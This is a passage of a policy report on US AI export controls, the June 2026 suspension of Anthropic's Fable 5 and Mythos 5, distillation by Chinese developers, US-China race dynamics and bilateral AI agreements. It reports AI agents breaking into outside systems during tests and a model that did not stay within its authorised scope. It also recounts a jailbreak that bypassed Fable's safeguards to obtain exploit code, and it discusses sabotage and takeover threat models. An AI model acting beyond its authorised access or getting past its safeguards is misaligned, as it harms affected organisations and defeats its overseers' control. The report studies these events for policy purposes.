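The limit on renting chips, which starts to apply to existing data centres in February 2027, will allow something close to an experiment, because some Chinese developers depend on rented chips much more than others. If the controls slow model progress, the developers that depend most on renting should fall behind Chinese rivals that have their own chips. This comparison avoids some of the problems of comparing China with the United States, since tighter American defences against distillation would affect both groups of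 Chinese developers. It would require private benchmarks that developers cannot train for, and the American centre that ran the best-documented tests of this kind stopped publishing its results last summer.

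## Can the United States restrict access to models as well as chips?

The US government can restrict access to AI models, and did so for 18 days in June 2026, but it cannot contain models as well as it can chips. The June order was meant to keep two Anthropic models from foreigners, but it also cut off Americans.

### Weights, access and know-how

A government that wants to keep a model from China could try to control its weights (the trained parameters), online access to it, or the knowledge of how to build it.

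Weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive. A data-centre connection of ten gigabits per second could send it abroad in under 15 minutes. Smugglers have to move every chip they want to supply, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights, and the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Until a copy is stolen, though, a company can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, which makes them the easiest of the three to protect.

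People who use a model through a service never receive the weights, and the company can cut them off at any time. Nobody can cut off access to an ordinary chip already in Shenzhen. The difficulty is identifying the users. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that export officials track physical goods through serial numbers and site visits, while a cloud customer may only have to give an email address. Software that disguises a user's location is cheap, and an American can forward the model's answers to someone abroad.

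Knowledge is the hardest to contain because engineers who change jobs remember which training methods worked. The government can restrict confidential technical information, but if it restricts too much, American companies lose the foreign researchers who produce some of it.

### The rule on unpublished weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some closed models on the export control list for the first time. This control applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly what 30,000 H100 chips could perform in 100 days at 40% of their top speed.

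The rule exempted open weights because nobody can contain them in practice after publication, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download something better for free. This was sensible, but it let a developer escape the control by publishing its weights.

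In June 2026 the control on weights was still in the regulations, since it was not formally repealed until that November, but officials had promised not to enforce it. Enforcing it would not have helped them much. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that a control on weights would not reach ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would mainly affect the company's foreign employees.

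### The June suspension

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against hacking and was for the public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign nationals' access; Anthropic switches both models off for everyone |
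| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government over the order |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The US government ordered Anthropic in a private letter to suspend access to its Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

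Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to agree to the letter. DOE therefore had no guaranteed say in an order that could have cut off foreign scientists at its laboratories.

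### What Amazon found

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

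Anthropic says the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the attack code, even its own much less capable Haiku 4.5.

Both sides could be right that something got through Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to slip past. Someone can therefore bypass a classifier and still get only ordinary help with fixing software. A "universal" jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a range of attacks, would be much worse. Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable.

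Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The government published no such analysis. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI is the office that does such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order was issued, but the case for recalling the model was weak on the public evidence.

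### Why it ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to work with official testers, computing time and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. In the letter lifting the ban on Fable, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

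If the original flaw was as small as Anthropic says, the promises probably mattered more to the government than the classifier did. Officials also had reason to settle because a long ban could have damaged confidence in American AI companies generally.

The episode put pressure on companies to follow the voluntary testing system that Trump had set up ten days before the letter. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the system. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said this restriction should not become the long-term default.

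### Was it an export?

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The harder problem is that a Fable user gets answers to questions but never sees the weights or the source code. A "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, called a "deemed export", but BIS has said that potential access is not enough to count as a release. It had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

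Commerce could argue that someone who asks enough questions can copy the model's abilities. The essay counters that a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code of an ordinary program from the finished version, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished version as a deemed export. Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would support blocking those answers, but a ban on every foreign user would need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers.

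Congress could settle part of this question by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. But BIS has removed model weights from its control list, and the agency would probably have to list them again before the law could do much to restrict access to them.

### Allies and foreign staff

Britain asked for an exemption the weekend after the order, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). The order shut Britain out even though its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release. Before the ban, Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

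The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. European researchers agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes one who wants an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could build anything like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats.

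An American company might have Fable built into its programming tools without knowing which employees' requests reached it. The National Law Review warned that even indirect use by a foreign employee could count as an export. Commerce eventually recognised this problem in its letter of 26 June, which allowed foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations to use Mythos.

The national laboratories were probably less exposed, because the government had already banned Anthropic's technology after the Pentagon dispute. A similar order against OpenAI or Google could harm them more. The Chinese battery scientist at Argonne would lose access to the model, and so would a British colleague, even on a project with public results. The laboratories could sort their staff by nationality, which Anthropic could not do with its customers. University teams on the Genesis platform would find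 that harder.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. The developer sends the model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

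In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, including more than 13 million by MiniMax and about 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and other account data, but it did not publish the underlying records. The White House has also accused Chinese developers of distilling American models.

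These numbers are large for a breach of a company's terms but small for training a model. If answers averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 16 billion tokens, while developers train leading models on trillions. The Chinese companies must therefore have had capable models already. The copying may still have helped them a good deal, because a relatively small set of good worked solutions can improve a model's coding or reasoning. But 150,000 exchanges cannot explain most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

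Similar answers from two models are weak evidence of distillation, because the internet contains a lot of chatbot-written text that any developer may collect by accident. Account records are much stronger evidence, and Anthropic could let an independent examiner check them without making its customers' conversations public.

Asking users for their nationality would do little to stop distillation, since people who open thousands of fake accounts can also give a false nationality. Companies would do better to verify large customers, limit suspicious bulk use and tell one another about the accounts they catch. Even then, a distiller could spread its questions across many accounts, and stricter checks would inconvenience honest users.

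### What access limits can achieve

Limiting access to a model can delay the spread of its capabilities. If the best open-weight models are four to eight months behind, a new hacking ability may stay with a few American companies for about that long, and trusted partners can use the delay to repair their software. This is a good reason to release a model like Mythos in stages. The benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up and disappears once they have the same ability. If Anthropic's tests are right, open-weight models could already do everything in the Amazon report. Foreign users who lost access to Fable under the order could still use Kimi.

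The limits also carry a commercial cost. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on customers around the world adopting their best models. A hospital in Germany, for example, now has to consider that the US government could cut off its access to an American model overnight. Running a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers would carry other risks, but nobody could cut off the hospital's access.

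Safety research could suffer too. Amazon's researchers reported a weakness, and within days the government forced a product off the market. Another company might respond by giving outsiders less access, or by making testers promise not to contact officials. Foreign researchers would find it harder to check American models.

Anthropic and its partners have proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. The government could adopt a similar system and publish the score at which it would act. Before ordering a recall, it should also compare the jailbroken model with the best open-weight models, as the Diffusion Rule did for model weights. Any recall should exempt people testing or repairing the model.

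## Does competition with China force a choice between speed and safety?

The government's recall of Fable took an American model off the market for 18 days. Opponents of AI regulation worry that enough delays like this would cost the United States its lead over China. Their argument depends on three premises:

1. Safety work takes time that a developer could have spent improving its models.
2. China will not slow down if the United States does.
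3. Coming second would be worse for the United States than the extra risk it takes by hurrying.

President Trump gave a short version of the argument in September 2026, when he played down calls to slow the industry and said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). All three premises are true of some safety measures and some kinds of AI, but the argument is weak when people apply it to safety measures in general.

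### A model of the race

The best-known formal version comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

score = capability − safety

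The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, to 1, where it considers that win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and enmity are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. Both start with a safety level of 0.9. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth 0.9 points more to it than losing, so it gains 0.009 points on average. The cut also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it 0.005. Cutting safety pays, so both teams keep doing it until the gain equals the cost:

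safety = µ / (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

In this example they stop at 0.5. Half of such races end in disaster, although both teams would have done better by staying at 0.9. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
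| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. The three researchers were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Teams take fewer safety precautions when they learn they are weak and try to catch up, or when they lead but see a rival close behind.

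When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, again up to 1. This is a good argument for chip controls as a safety policy, because a leader with a larger lead can be more careful. But the controls may also make the two countries more hostile. A leader that is 0.3 ahead with an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the controls increased its lead to 0.4 and its enmity to 0.8, it would choose 0.5, and the race would be more dangerous.

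### Where the model fits badly

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another for customers and staff, and would do so even if China had no advanced chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more competitors shifts its resources towards speed. Some of the pressure to move fast that American companies blame on China therefore comes from their competition with each other.

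The model also has a single finish line, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and can learn from smaller accidents. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the race into many rounds. If others find out that a developer has ignored safety in a round, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. A company that expects this has a selfish reason to be careful, even when its rivals are not.

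Armstrong and his co-authors treat each team's capability as independent of the others', but Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, so they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down.

The hardest finding to apply is that teams race more safely when they know less about each other's abilities, because governments that want to slow down together need to know whether the other side is doing so. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because the teams in Armstrong's model never try to hold one another to an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

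The percentages in the table are therefore not a forecast for the United States and China. The model is more useful for considering whether a policy changes the number of racers, their hostility or the size of the lead.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at practice tasks. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

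OpenAI paused again in late September after another incident, this time stopping training of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

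The best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind in 2026, so a two-week pause used up roughly 6% to 12% of the American lead. That suggests American companies can afford to stop for a few weeks when something goes wrong. But the comparison is rough, for several reasons:

- The August pauses covered only part of each company's work, so two weeks on the calendar may have cost less than two weeks of progress.
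- The lead compares models that companies have released, and American companies often have better ones in-house.
- Pauses add up. Four three-week pauses in a year would take almost three months.
- If AI systems begin to improve themselves in a fast loop, a few weeks at the start of it could matter more than several months do now.

The companies paused despite strong competition, so competition does not make every pause impossible, but it does seem to affect what they will promise in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor could just as well be OpenAI as a Chinese company. The policy resembles Armstrong's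 model, in which the leader's caution depends on its lead.

Trump also backed away from a commitment when he abandoned the signing of an order on AI oversight on 21 May and signed a weaker, voluntary one on 2 June. Fear of falling behind China would explain this, but so would lobbying or a quarrel among his advisers, and the dates alone don't establish which mattered most. The final order's review lasts at most 30 days and could overlap with the company's own tests, so even a compulsory version might have reduced the US lead over China only slightly.

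### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a much longer slowdown than any of these pauses. He believes AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems help to build their successors. He also worries that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly as the ones in OpenAI's July incident could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

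The second reason is better supported than the first. Nobody disputes that the July incident happened, but his forecast of what comes next is a guess. Epoch's capabilities index was still rising at about its usual rate in September.

Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
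2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Some of this would need government help, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

He thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. Today's models can deceive people and hack computers, so researchers now have something to study. He says an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

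Most estimates put the American lead at less than a year or two. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that Amodei himself thinks the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. He wants the United States to widen it by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from China and cracking down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). His plan also includes better protection against model theft and distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express).

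Amodei has an obvious conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A slowdown that preserved the companies' current ranking would benefit Anthropic.

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), partly answers this objection by asking for laws that would bind Anthropic too. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

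### Would China keep going?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and buy the same training data for less a few months later. If so, a six-month American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers too, and shorten the American lead by less than six months.

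The article relies on an IFP estimate that starts from compute. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation lets Chinese companies close about half of that lead. So if American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less material to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change.

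A release delay protects the lead well but does little about the summer's accidents, which happened while companies were testing their own models. Limiting the compute companies use for training would address these accidents more directly, but it would also shrink the lead. Going from two to sixteen takes three doublings, so IFP's figures imply that each doubling of compute adds about three months to the lead. Halving their compute would therefore set American companies back about three months, or roughly half of the lead that remains after distillation. ChinaTalk also expects such limits to shrink the American lead but probably not end it.

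These estimates depend heavily on how much China gains from distillation, and the evidence on that is thin. The gains may also be falling. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences work, the United States starts with a bigger lead, but delaying releases does less to slow China.

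Being behind could also make Chinese developers more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a game imitating an AI race chose unsafe development more often when they were losing, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. If companies behave the same way, a bigger American lead would let American developers be more careful but push Chinese developers to be less careful. This is weak evidence about real companies, however, because players in an experiment do not answer to a government or to shareholders.

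Beijing's stated objection is to the conditions attached to a slowdown, and it has not said it would refuse to slow down. After Amodei's essay, a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also kept China from getting the best chips.

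Chinese leaders have their own reasons to worry about AI. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework to govern it, and the minister of state security wants China to move faster in building a system to manage AI's risks. Beijing gave up nothing by making these statements. But the United States has not offered to slow down if China does too, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond, and Americans who say that China will never slow down are guessing.

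### Is coming second worse than an accident?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The Genesis Mission is also likened to the Manhattan Project, but it mostly applies AI to science.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes such a project as a desert compound where the government gathers chips and top researchers. It objects that satellites could easily spot the compound and that China would not wait quietly for the Americans to finish. It adds that many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, which would clash with the security rules at the weapons laboratories and with the bills to extend those rules.

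*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is self-defeating. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build a superintelligence (in the researchers' sense, not the administration's) would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A rival that believed this would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system that could defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the rest of their own country, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

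The same paper gives an example of why a government might race anyway. Suppose American leaders think that building a superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider as bad as losing control. Building it then looks like the smaller risk. But holding back becomes less risky if haste raises the American risk above 20%, or if an agreement lowers the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. That chance also depends on what the Americans do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

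Even the lower figure is very high by historical standards. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

Katzke and Futerman see the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Supporters of racing usually see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, the chance would have to be more than one in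 two. The case for cooperation therefore depends on how dangerous leaders think the race is and how much they trust each other.

The argument applies only to a technology that could decide a war at once. Trump and Xi may simply want better weapons, faster growth and more exports. Those gains are gradual, and a country a few months behind can still get most of them. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks what a "lead" would be in, how big it would be and how long it would last. He points out that factories, energy and alliances also affect a country's strength. For ordinary AI progress, the harm of coming second is therefore real but limited, and would rarely justify a serious risk of disaster.

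### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the threat of sabotage already discourages a dash for superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to a decisive advantage could respond in stages:

1. Its spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Its agents or hackers secretly damage the training, so that the finished model performs badly.
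3. It openly attacks the computers' cooling or power supply through cyberspace.
4. It bombs the data centre.
5. It widens the conflict or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Defending against all this would be very hard. The three authors say an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and insiders could still sabotage it. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to state clearly what would provoke each response, to allow some insight into data centres and to build them far from cities.

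The main difficulty is deciding when to attack. A nuclear missile launch is easy to recognize, but there is no clear sign that a training run has become too dangerous to ignore. One government might see a bid for world domination in what another considers an ordinary new model. The incidents of 2026 add a further problem, because a country that finds an intruder in its computers may not know whether a rival government sent it or an AI agent got there on its own. The country could then retaliate for an accident and start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

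Deterrence also does little to prevent gradual progress. If American companies improve their models by a few percent each month, Beijing may never see a moment that justifies bombing a data centre. The threat of sabotage could still make leaders less keen on a huge secret project, but it cannot replace routine testing and containment of models.

### Which safety measures slow the country down

Protecting model weights makes a country both faster and safer than its rival. If China stole the weights of the best American model, it could gain months of progress at once and run the model without its safeguards. Strong security slows researchers a little, but a theft would erase much more of the country's lead. Keeping agents from reaching the internet during tests has similar benefits. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests reliability also helps commercially, since few customers want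 an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

The race argument also barely applies to most work at the national laboratories. If DOE spent a week checking whether an AI agent's chemistry experiment was safe, a battery project would finish a week later, but American companies would still have the best models. DOE therefore cannot use competition with China as a general reason to skip safety tests in the Genesis Mission, although it might have to weigh speed against safety in urgent defence work.

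Some measures involve smaller conflicts. Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, but it deprives outside researchers of evidence about how models misbehave. Embedded evaluators could look at the reasoning in private, but everyone given an employee's access is one more person a foreign spy could recruit. Companies can keep the checks and reduce that risk by vetting evaluators and recording what they look at.

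Speed and safety are hardest to reconcile when AI systems do AI research. This may be the fastest way to improve models, but it is also where people could most easily lose track of what the systems are doing. Limiting it would directly slow American companies, and a Chinese company that ignored the same limit could catch up. Sharing safety techniques with China raises a similar problem, because a method that keeps agents under control also makes them more useful to an army. The US government would risk little by sharing a method for preventing accidental break-ins, but it would have to think much harder about sharing one that made Chinese military agents more dependable.

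## What have the United States and China agreed about AI risk, and could it be verified?

The United States and China have agreed to keep talking about AI risk, to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration also describes an understanding about other military decisions. None of this is a treaty or limits what either country may build.

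| Date and place | What the two sides agreed or announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | Officials discussed AI risks | No joint statement |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | In both governments' written accounts |
| 25 September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | In both governments' written accounts, with different names |
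| 10 November 2026, New York | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share testing practices | A plan, in an American speech |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | In no written statement |

At the Geneva talks, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

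The Lima statement is the clearest promise so far, but it committed both sides to little that was new. American policy already required a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and China had announced no plan to let AI make its own. The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons. It would still be satisfied if an AI warning system raised a false alarm and a president had ten minutes to respond, because a human would be making the decision.

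### The September agreement

Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026 during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place by November. The White House also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

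The Chinese account matches this in substance. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same dialogue, the same channel and a next round in November. The White House added that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept calling it AI.

China's Commerce Ministry counts the New York session as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks two years earlier. Putting AI under the trade talks gives it a regular place on the agenda of two powerful officials, but also makes it easier for either government to delay safety discussions over a trade dispute about soybeans or magnets.

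Neither government has defined an "incident". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Bessent has also suggested discussing how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). In November he still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, so it may not be working yet.

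### Did the November exchange take place?

As of 4 December 2026, there was no known announcement that the November exchange had taken place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN, later gave the date as 27 November and said both sides had confirmed it.

China's Commerce Ministry publicises such meetings. It announced the farm talks held in Beijing on 23 and 24 November the day after they ended, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. That is a small reason to doubt that the AI meeting happened on schedule, although the two sides may have met quietly. The White House could also claim that Trump and Xi's conversation on 19 November was the promised exchange.

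It is unclear whether the two countries have shared any testing practices. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said, "We also expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American officials would first have to decide what they could share, because their cyber tests are classified.

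### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent gave two versions of the Shenzhen understanding on television the day after the meeting. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

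These are very different promises. Some warships have guns that detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version would seem to forbid such guns, but the second would allow them and would probably also allow a drone to choose its own targets once a commander had started the operation.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's embassy in Washington used nearly the same words. This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it is a general principle that does not mention the armed forces. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. The leaders could have written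 it down, since they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on reducing nuclear risks that day.

Even a precisely worded agreement would be almost impossible to verify, because a foreign observer can see that a missile has been launched but not whether an officer thought about it first. A tired officer who approves every recommendation on a screen would still technically be involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI advice unless governments define which decisions people must make. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

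KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI when he got home, but gave no details. At the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions could be consistent if the guardrails apply only to the United States and China, but without details there is nothing to verify yet.

### What Beijing wants

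China regulates AI at home more tightly than the United States does, at least for products the public uses. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Under a 2024 technical standard, they must keep at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

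Much of this is censorship. The first danger on the standard's list is content that violates "core socialist values". The 2023 rules also exempt systems that companies develop but do not offer to the public, so they would not have covered an accident like OpenAI's in July 2026. But Chinese companies are used to testing models for the government before release, so Beijing would not have to create a system from nothing under an agreement on testing. Official guidance has also begun to cover loss of control and help with weapons.

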